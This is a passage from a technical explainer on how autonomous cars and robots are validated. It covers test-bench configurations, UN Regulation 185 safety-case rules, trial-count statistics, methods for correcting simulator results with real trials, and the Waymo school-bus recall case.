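Testers then list everything their test bench offers under each heading and label each item real, emulated (a physical stand-in for the real one) or simulated.

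| What the test supplies | Real | Emulated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Test driver | Robot that moves the steering wheel | Driver model |
| Sensor | Production radar | Pre-production radar | Radar model |
| Movable object | Production car | Balloon car | Vehicle model |
| Weather | Real rain | Artificial rain or a wetted lane | Rain model |

Testers next combine these elements in every possible way, and each combination is a candidate configuration. Every element has its own validity, running cost and computing time. For each test case, testers need a configuration that gives a result valid enough for the purpose without wasting time or money.

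Steimle and colleagues give the example of a simulator with two models of how a car moves. The simpler single-track model treats the two wheels of each axle as one, while the double-track model treats them separately. With one model of everything else, the simulator has two configurations, and most people would call both "simulation". The single-track model may be good enough for one test case while another requires the double-track model.

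The single-track model is probably enough for a car following a gentle bend on a dry motorway. In a sharp swerve, weight shifts to the outer wheels and the tyres get close to their limit of grip, so the difference between the left and right wheels can determine whether the car skids.

The choice of model also affects computing time. Suppose a run takes one second with the simple model and ten seconds with the complex one, and 500 of 10,000 cases need the complex model. Running those 500 on the complex model and the rest on the simple one takes about four hours. Running every case on the complex model takes about 28 hours. Running every case on the simple model takes less than three hours, but the results for those 500 cases are unreliable.

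Experts usually make this choice by hand, then compare graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. Steimle and colleagues argue that such judgements are subjective and too slow. They cite Amersbach, who calculated 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of scenarios and still had 120 million after applying his reduction method. They warn that such figures depend on many assumptions, but even a far smaller number would be too large for experts to sort by hand. They therefore want a computer to assign the cases eventually, although in 2021 their method still relied on experts for some input.

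The hardest part is deciding what is "sufficiently valid". The paper uses this phrase instead of "valid" because no simulation model is valid for every purpose. Labelling an element "emulated" doesn't settle the question. The paper defines an emulated element as one that behaves like the real one, but also notes that sensor data from a balloon car may differ from that of a real car. Two models that are each sound can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, a rain model may add drops to the camera image while the radar model ignores the rain, so the simulated radar performs as it would in clear weather. Testers therefore have to compare both the individual parts and the whole configuration with reality.

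A robotics team could use the same approach, but its list would need separate entries for contact and friction, which don't appear in a scheme designed for cars.

### How companies choose in practice

The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed also match tests to the evidence they need, but less formally. They consider the function and its requirements, the system's maturity, the driving data they have and the capabilities of each available test environment. One, a researcher at a vehicle manufacturer, asks whether a particular environment can supply the required evidence, much as Steimle and colleagues recommend.

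Eight of the nine practitioners described replacing models in stages with real software, hardware and finally a whole vehicle. The order isn't strict, and teams return to earlier stages when the software or the scenarios change. Two interviewees stressed moving suitable tests to simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. Physical tests are still necessary when the evidence depends on hardware, communication delays, sensor effects or realistic surroundings.

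According to one chief engineer, testers could often represent the surroundings of older, rule-based systems as a list of objects, but systems that rely on trained models increasingly need large amounts of data from several kinds of sensor. This change affects the choice of configuration. A simulator that outputs only "pedestrian, 12 m ahead" can test a separate planning module, but it doesn't produce the images needed to test a policy that turns camera pictures directly into steering.

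Another interviewee, at a testing service provider, said that before a vehicle test can begin, engineers may have to install cameras, satellite positioning, communication equipment and devices that read the car's internal signals. Cost per hour of operation, one of the characteristics in Steimle and colleagues' scheme, would not include this preparation. If it takes six weeks, a team with only ten test cases may be better off renting an already equipped vehicle.

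The weaknesses that limited the practitioners' confidence resemble the five premises. They concern unsuitable scenarios, differences between simulation and reality or between the tested and deployed system, limited observation of events, and uncertainty about when the evidence is sufficient. The researchers already knew seven of the nine interviewees or had contacts at their companies from earlier projects, so the study can't show how common any of these practices is.

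### What the UN rules require

Regulators have to judge a manufacturer's choice of tests from outside the company. In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, now numbered 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

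A companion Global Technical Regulation covers countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation.

Both texts require the manufacturer to present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the companion text.

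The evidence comes from virtual, track and real-world tests, called pillars in the regulation. There is no general list of which claims each pillar should support. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer therefore decides how to divide the claims among the pillars and has to justify that decision.

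Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the regulation's paragraphs on coverage. Paragraph 7.3.2.16 requires the manufacturer to explain how it selected its scenarios and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 requires assessors to verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is sufficient to support the claims in the safety case. Under paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.5, they also check the tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance".

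The scenarios have to cover normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, system failures such as a broken sensor, and conditions at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain.

Combining coverage from different test methods can hide a weak test. If a manufacturer covered heavy rain only in simulation, using a radar model that ignores raindrops, the grid of conditions would have no gap even though nobody had tested the radar in rain. The requirement for credible test environments addresses this problem.

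According to UN News, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley reports that simulation tools must be credible and that people must understand their limits well enough to rely on the results. Authorities judge whether the environments and evidence are suitable, and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, set out what this could mean in practice. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and follow the UN working party's multi-pillar approach. In their framework, virtual tests cover many scenarios quickly and safely, while track and road tests complement them and help to validate the models. They would want documented validation of:

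- the scenario database and the tools that select scenarios from it
- the methods that turn these into test scenarios and choose their speeds, distances and other values
- the track equipment, including vehicles, dummies, obstacles that block the view and measuring instruments
- the simulation software and its models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings

If a tool has no such documents, the manufacturer has to validate it and add the results to the safety case. Waymo's track tests showed why obstacles belong on the list. The parked cars in those tests failed to hide the dummies from Waymo's sensors.

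Op den Camp and de Gelder also show that the wording of a requirement affects what evidence it needs, using examples from an earlier UN regulation, No. 157. A minimum following distance is specific enough to check with a table of pass-or-fail test cases. A ban on reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions requires an argument about which collisions those are, supported by statistics and a comparison with a competent human driver. The regulation also requires the car to aim for stable motion within its lane, so as not to confuse others, but it gives no strict measure for this, and the manufacturer has to describe how the car behaves.

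Authorities can also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would allow virtual confirmatory tests if they stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a separate proposal from SAE, the engineering standards body, in which the purpose of the tests is to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. However, if an assessor used the manufacturer's own simulator, a wrong friction value would produce the same wrong result again. A few physical tests of doubtful cases would be a more independent check.

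In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" without independent evaluation, because US manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles. This is a serious objection to adopting the companion text in the United States without an outside assessor. The objection is weaker where an authority has to approve the vehicle first, though that authority still needs staff who can find a flaw in a simulator. Consumer Reports also asks for a measurable definition of a competent and careful human driver, the standard that the draft sets for automated vehicles.

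Claims about how often something happens need miles driven. Consumer Reports points out that crash counts can't support an informed judgement without the distance driven. Miles alone don't show which situations the system has met, but Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes further than the paragraphs it quotes when it says that under the regulation, miles driven are not evidence.

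Regulators have not settled how credible a virtual test must be to replace a physical one. At a workshop on virtual alternatives to physical tests in other UN regulations, participants discussed a British and European Commission proposal based on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins were among the open issues.

### An update to the warehouse robot

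The warehouse team now wants to install release 2.1. It contains version 12 of the person detector and version 5 of the route planner, and it raises the arm's speed near the packing table from 0.12 to 0.15 m/s. The team starts with one claim for each change. The figures below are invented.

The team uses replay to test the claim that version 12 of the detector overlooks no more people in dim aisles than version 11. Replay works here because the images don't depend on which version processes them. The team runs the night-shift recordings at full speed on the robot's own computer. They would stop the update if version 12 overlooked more people, or if it overlooked fewer overall but had a new fault, such as missing people who crouch.

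This replay test may be unreliable if the new planner drives closer to the shelves than version 4 did. In that case, someone has to steer the robot along the new route by remote control and record the run before the team can rely on the replay result.

The second claim is that version 5 passes within half a metre of a walker less often than version 4. The team tests this in simulation because the robot and the walkers respond to each other. The team isn't sure how well the robot brakes on a dusty floor or how quickly walkers react, so it runs both planners under four combinations of braking performance and reaction time, with enough crossings to keep chance differences small.

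| Braking | Walkers' reaction time | Close passes per 1,000 crossings, version 4 | Close passes per 1,000 crossings, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12 | 7 |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 s | 20 | 15 |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.5 s | 15 | 14 |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 s | 24 | 33 |

Version 5 does better in three of the four rows but much worse with weak brakes and slow walkers, which the average would hide. Since more simulated crossings wouldn't help, the team loads the robot with its heaviest box and measures its braking on the dustiest part of the floor, which takes an afternoon. If the result is 1.5 m/s², version 5 can go on to supervised runs. If it is 1.0 m/s², the team lowers the speed limit and repeats the simulation, or keeps version 4.

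The third claim, that the contact force on a hand trapped at the packing table stays below 140 N, needs constrained physical testing. By the spring formula used for the dummy hand, the faster arm, with 10 kg of moving parts, should reach 130 N, or 142 N if a 2 kg box in the gripper adds its full mass. These results are too close to the limit to rely on the calculation, so the team clamps the measuring device to the table and drives the loaded arm into it at several points. If any reading exceeds 140 N, the team lowers the arm's speed for heavy boxes or keeps the fence up.

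After any fix, the team has to work out which earlier results still apply. If it fits softer gripper pads, it has to measure the force again and check that the robot can still hold its boxes. The detector's replay result still applies as long as the camera's view, the computer and the software stay the same.

None of the three tests shows how the packers will react to a robot that brakes later than the one they know. A supervisor therefore accompanies the robot for the first weeks, while the team measures how quickly people step aside. If they typically take two seconds, longer than any reaction time in the simulation, the team has to compare the planners again using the measured times before the supervisor leaves.

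## How many trials a claim needs, and how to combine simulated and physical ones

The last of the five premises, that there were enough trials, is the only one that can be checked largely by arithmetic. The number needed depends on the claim. Ten trials can be enough to show that a policy nearly always fails, but no test team can drive far enough before release to show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do.

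### How precise is a success rate?

A robot that succeeds in 63 of 70 trials has an observed success rate of 90%. Its true rate, which it would approach over endless trials under the same conditions, may be higher or lower. The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For *k* successes in *n* trials, its limits satisfy two conditions:

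- If the true rate were at the lower limit, the chance of *k* or more successes would be 2.5%.
- If the true rate were at the upper limit, the chance of *k* or fewer successes would be 2.5%.

Both conditions use the binomial formula, in which *p* is the true rate and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to arrange *i* successes among *n* trials:

probability of exactly *i* successes = C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

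Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. In NVIDIA's example, a 90% success rate in 70 runs gives an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%, or about two percentage points either way. Nearly 15 times as many runs make the interval about a quarter as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

For planning, a simpler approximation is often good enough:

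half-width ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The half-width is largest at a success rate of 50%, where 96 trials give ±10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how to test them, therefore estimates that reporting a single rate takes about 100 real trials. The approximation fails near 0 and 100%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a half-width of zero, whereas *Physical AI* gives an exact lower limit of 83.2%.

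All these figures assume independent trials. If a team runs ten trials at each of ten camera positions, and the trials at each position always end the same way, the 100 trials provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

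(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 2,000 crossings without a collision, the warehouse team can claim with 95% confidence that the robot collides in no more than 0.15% of such crossings.

To show that a car fails no more than once in a million kilometres, a team needs three million kilometres without a failure. With one failure, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres, and with two, to 6.3 million.

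Even a car that meets the requirement will often fail the test. A car that fails once in two million kilometres, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of driving three million without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. A team should therefore plan for more than the minimum distance unless it expects the car to be far better than required.

### How far must a car drive to prove that it is safer than people?

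*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the classic estimates, starting from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

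Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The random variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√(number of deaths). This falls to 20% after about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the car is really 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

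Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large operator could now reach the first distance, although that distance is enough only if nobody dies. The other two are still far out of reach. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers after far fewer miles. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, because the two kinds of crash may have different causes.

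The calculations also assume that every mile carries the same risk, that crashes are independent and that the fleet drives the same mix of roads and weather as the people in the comparison. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can violate the first two assumptions. If a fleet drives 250 million miles under ten software releases, the latest release may account for only 25 million of them. A team can count the earlier miles only if it has reason to believe the updates did not make the car more dangerous.

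Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to use such grounds. The team states only what it can justify beforehand, for example that it is 90% confident the failure rate is below a certain value. It then calculates the most pessimistic result across all prior distributions that fit this statement. This can reduce the distance required, but only as far as the prior evidence justifies.

A long list of repaired faults can't replace test distance as evidence of a low failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would barely change the failure rate, while fixing one that often causes failures could halve it.

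### Separating two policies

Suppose one policy's true success rate is 70% and another's is 80%. A common formula for the number of trials per policy is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Policies at 70% and 80% need 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 trials each. A slightly more accurate version of the formula gives 294 for these policies and 356, the figure in *Physical AI*, for policies at 60% and 70%.

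| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | about 40 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,100 |

Pantograph's six robots completed 160 trials in a day and a half. At that pace, the comparison between policies with success rates of 70% and 80% would take five and a half days. With only 50 trials per policy, a statistical test would detect the difference about one time in five, and the worse policy would have the higher measured success rate about one time in ten.

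Running both policies from the same starting situations can reduce the number of trials needed. The team then compares only the situations where one policy succeeds and the other fails, since the rest don't show which is better. In Hickok's real trials, the agent that combined GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in ten cases where Galaxea 0.5 alone failed, and the reverse happened in five. If the two were equally good, each of these 15 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 30% of the time. The agent's higher success rate, 64% against 53%, could therefore easily be chance. In simulation the split was 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only 4% of the time.

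Many teams check results as they come in and stop once one policy is clearly ahead. With an ordinary significance test, checking ten times at even intervals raises the chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies from 5% to about 19%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that allows a team to stop at any time. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

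new total = old total × (1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy))

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the test sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, before using the pair's results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the total does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the total reaches 20, the team can stop and conclude at the 5% level that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

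Snyder and colleagues applied several such tests to the Toyota Research Institute's results on five long tasks, with up to 50 real trials per policy and task. The most efficient test that used only success or failure reached a decision on two tasks, after 15 and 23 trials per policy. N-SCORE, applied to the share of milestones completed, reached a decision on four. It needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for the best success-or-failure test and 500 for the full experiment. An older method needed only 260 trials with the same milestone scores, so most of the gain came from the scores and early stopping rather than from N-SCORE. A policy with a higher partial score doesn't necessarily finish more tasks.

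### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team that needs 300 trials may be able to run only 100 on the real robot but 10,000 in simulation. Suppose the robot succeeds in 69% of the simulated trials. The team then picks 100 of those trials at random and repeats them on the real robot from the same starting situations. In these pairs, the simulated robot succeeds 73 times and the real one 64 times, so the simulated success rate is nine percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 69 − 9 = 60%.

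The real trials alone would have given 64%. The correction is lower because the 100 situations happened to be slightly easy, as the simulator's 73% on them shows when compared with 69% overall. In general,

estimate = average of *S* over the extra simulated runs + average of (*R* − *S*) over the pairs

Here *R* is the real outcome and *S* the simulated one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is always too optimistic, as long as the pairs and the extra runs come from the same mix of situations. With *n* pairs and *N* extra simulated runs, its variance is

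variance ≈ Var(*R* − *S*)/*n* + Var(*S*)/*N*

Simulated runs are cheap, so the team can make the second term very small. The first term depends on how much the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies from pair to pair. This difference is 0 when the outcomes agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so

Var(*R* − *S*) = share of pairs that disagree − bias²

The bias is the simulated success rate minus the real one. For comparison, a real trial on its own has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true success rate. At a rate of 60%, the variance is 0.24.

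As an example, suppose two simulators are used to test a policy with a 60% success rate. The first disagrees with the physical result in 9% of paired trials, always because the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails. The second disagrees in 44% of pairs and overestimates the success rate by 31 percentage points. The 9% and 44% are the lowest and highest disagreement rates in Hickok's SO-101 Bench, but the 60% success rate and the pairing of 44% with a 31-point bias are assumptions for illustration.

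| | 9% disagreement | 44% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success rate | 69% | 91% |
| Variance per pair | 0.09 − 0.09² ≈ 0.08 | 0.44 − 0.31² ≈ 0.34 |
| Value of one paired trial, in ordinary real trials | about 3 | about 0.7 |
| 95% margin after 100 pairs | ±5.6 points | ±11.5 points |

Without any simulation, 100 real trials would give a margin of ±9.6 points. Using the first simulator narrows the margin about as much as running 200 more real trials would. The team would have had a narrower margin without the second simulator. The formula removes that simulator's bias, but its random disagreements with the real results add more uncertainty than the simulated trials remove.

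### Giving the simulator the right weight

The remedy is to multiply the simulated outcomes by a weight *w*:

estimate = *w* × average of *S* over the extra runs + average of (*R* − *w* × *S*) over the pairs

A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With a very large number of simulated runs, the best weight is the covariance of *R* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. The variance then becomes

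variance = (1 − *r*²) × Var(*R*)/*n*

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. Since *r*² can't be negative, the best weight never makes the estimate worse than real trials alone. This is the method of control variates, in which a cheap quantity with a well-known average helps to estimate an expensive one.

For the simulator with 9% disagreement, *r* is 0.82 and the best weight is 0.87, which lowers the variance per pair from 0.082 to 0.078. For the simulator with 44% disagreement, *r* is −0.08 and the best weight is close to zero, so the variance returns to about 0.24. That simulator provides almost no information about individual trials. Its outcomes match the physical ones 56% of the time, while two unrelated series with success rates of 60% and 91% would match 58% of the time.

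This *r* is calculated across individual trials of one policy. The high correlations in earlier studies were mostly calculated across the success rates of different policies, so they don't show how well a simulator predicts whether a particular attempt will succeed. A trial-level correlation of 0.5 saves at most a quarter of the real trials, and saving half requires a correlation of about 0.7.

In practice, the team must estimate the weight from its pairs, and with 20 pairs a chance correlation can make the simulator look useful. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also adds a small bias, which the team can avoid by setting some pairs aside only for choosing the weight.

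### What real robots and cars have gained

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the unweighted approach, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm. In the first experiment, they assessed how well a policy they had trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored partial progress as well as complete success.

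Each comparison used 60 paired objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones. To reduce random disagreement, the researchers averaged each object's real score over five starting positions, for a total of 300 real attempts, and its simulated score over 100 slightly varied positions. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval.

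In a second experiment, they tested π0, a general-purpose policy, with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot did well from the remaining three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left.

The experiment also departs from the theory by drawing its additional simulated objects from a public library rather than the collection of real objects, because no large library of matching real and simulated objects exists. The researchers removed object types that had no real counterpart, but the remaining objects may still be easier or harder to grasp than the real ones. If the simulated robot scored 70% on the library objects and 60% on copies of the real ones, the estimate would be ten points too high,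 and the real trials would not correct it.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the weighted approach to cars in *Sim2Val*. They reconstructed 138 real drives through intersections in a simulator and added 781 simulation-only drives. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. They calculate that an equally precise estimate without the simulator would have required 807 real drives, almost six times as many.

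The correlation was high partly because the simulator reconstructed the same scenes and used the same driving policy, and partly because a distance contains more information than a pass or fail. The result doesn't carry over to collisions, because two cars can have the same average closest distance even if only one of them occasionally has a collision.

A test with a four-legged robot was less successful. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed commanded speeds in 200 paired trials, and the correlation with simulation was only 0.07. They then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated result and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But they could no longer use those 50 pairs in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%. They equate a similar reduction with 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out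 the pairs used for training.

Combined estimates can also look more precise than they are. Badithela and colleagues compared methods using one simulator as a stand-in for reality, so they could calculate the true average closely. The control-variate intervals from *Sim2Val* contained that average less often than their stated confidence level, and adding simulated runs could make this worse. SureSim's intervals are valid even for small samples, but this guarantee often makes them wider than approximate intervals.

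Pairing can be difficult because testers may not know the exact position of every object on a real table. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a trained model that predicts the outcome from a description of the situation. For a block-stacking robot, they trained the model on 5,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real starting arrangements without running the robot, which is much quicker than running 200 trials. They use the average prediction for these photographs in place of the simulated average, and correct it using the 100 real attempts.

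The model must not predict the outcomes of attempts it trained on, because it could memorise them and make the correction look too precise. The researchers therefore divide the real attempts into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. The approach reduced the variance in the block-stacking test. Its largest reduction, 38.4%, came in a driving test that used results from five earlier versions of the policy. That would make each trial worth about 1.6 ordinary ones, but this test used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving.

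Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, combine simulation with a running total like the one in N-SCORE. Before each real result, their method places a bet based on a bank of simulators, and it adjusts the weight given to each simulator as results arrive. They prove that the resulting interval contains the true average with the stated probability, whichever simulators the team uses and whenever it stops testing.

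### Situations missing from the real trials

These corrections apply only to the mix of situations from which the real trials came. For example, if the warehouse floor is wet for a fifth of the robot's working time but the team runs all its paired trials on a dry floor, the corrections apply only to work on dry floors.

| Floor | Share of operation | Simulated success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
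| Dry | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Wet | 20% | 90% | 40% |

The dry-floor pairs show that the simulator's estimate is five points too high, so the team corrects it from 90% to 85%. The true rate is 85% on dry floors, where the robot spends 80% of its working time, and 40% on wet floors, where it spends the other 20%, which gives an overall rate of 76%. More dry-floor pairs and more simulated wet-floor trials would narrow the interval around 85% without moving it towards 76%. The team can correct the estimate only with real wet-floor trials, weighted by the share of working time the robot spends on wet floors.

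Even a correctly drawn sample can contain no rare failures. If 100 pairs include no collision in simulation or reality, every difference is zero, so the formula gives a correction of zero with no apparent uncertainty. But by the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a real collision in up to 3% of situations, and running ten million simulated crossings would not lower that bound. To show that real collisions occur less than once in 10,000 crossings, a team that relies on this correction alone would need about 30,000 real crossings in which the simulator missed no collision.

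## Did the fix work? Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its stop signals on. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo updated its software that November, but a year later regulators were still asking whether the update was adequate.

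### The inquiry, the update and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. The US regulator, NHTSA, learned of this from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

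Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the passes to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. As a result of the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made it drive on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such passes. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the next regular release. Waymo rolled it out gradually between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", which it doesn't describe.

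On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when, according to the district, Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* instead places the five passes after 17 November. The difference matters because cars were still receiving the update between those dates. Some or all of the five passes may have involved cars running the old software, so they don't show that the new software failed.

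The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a suitable fix and planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions. The company didn't explain why its figure was lower than the district's 19, but some of the other passes may have had a different cause.

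### After 17 November

A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus on 1 December, clearly after the update. The bus had already been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to an official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

Early that month, the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said "another two or three violations" followed. But Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* reports that Waymo described the meeting as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions".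 By that description, the session wasn't a pass-or-fail test, so the later violations don't mean that the software failed one.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus was on the other side of a five-lane street. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there were no crashes.

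By mid-January, the district had counted 24 passes. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is separate from the agency's investigation of the Santa Monica collision. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA states that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential. A recall query can lead to a demand for a further recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

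### Two versions of the question

"Did the fix work?" could mean two things. The narrow question is whether a waiting car with the release that had reached every car by 17 November still drives on because the software classifies the car as blocking the bus.

The broad question is whether Waymo's whole service, including its remote assistants, passes school buses less often than it did under the 20 August release, and rarely enough to keep operating during bus hours. This covers encounters on public roads where the bus's signals are active and the car has to stop. Somebody also has to decide what rate is low enough.

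The January pass shows why the two questions need separate answers. The car stopped, waited and requested help, so the November fix may have worked as Waymo designed it to. Hafezizadeh also said that some Waymo cars didn't stop for buses. The fault covered by the recall affects cars that were stopped or stopping, so fixing it might not help the cars that don't stop.

### What each method could have shown

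Waymo has not published its replay or simulation results for the fix, so outsiders can only work out what such tests could have established.

Replay suits the narrow question unusually well. If engineers feed the recordings of the 12 cited passes to the new version, it receives nearly the same input as it would on the road until the moment the old version drove off, because up to then the car was correctly slowing down or waiting. If the new version doesn't command the car to move at that moment, it has avoided the known mistake. The recorded car then drives on, so replay can't show that the new version would have waited until the signals stopped.

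The engineers also wrote the fix with these incidents in mind, so it should be expected to do well on them. It would be useful to add recordings of ordinary bus stops from before August, when the older software mostly waited correctly. If a new release commands the car to go where the older software correctly waited, it has a new fault. This comparison might have exposed the August change before it reached the streets.

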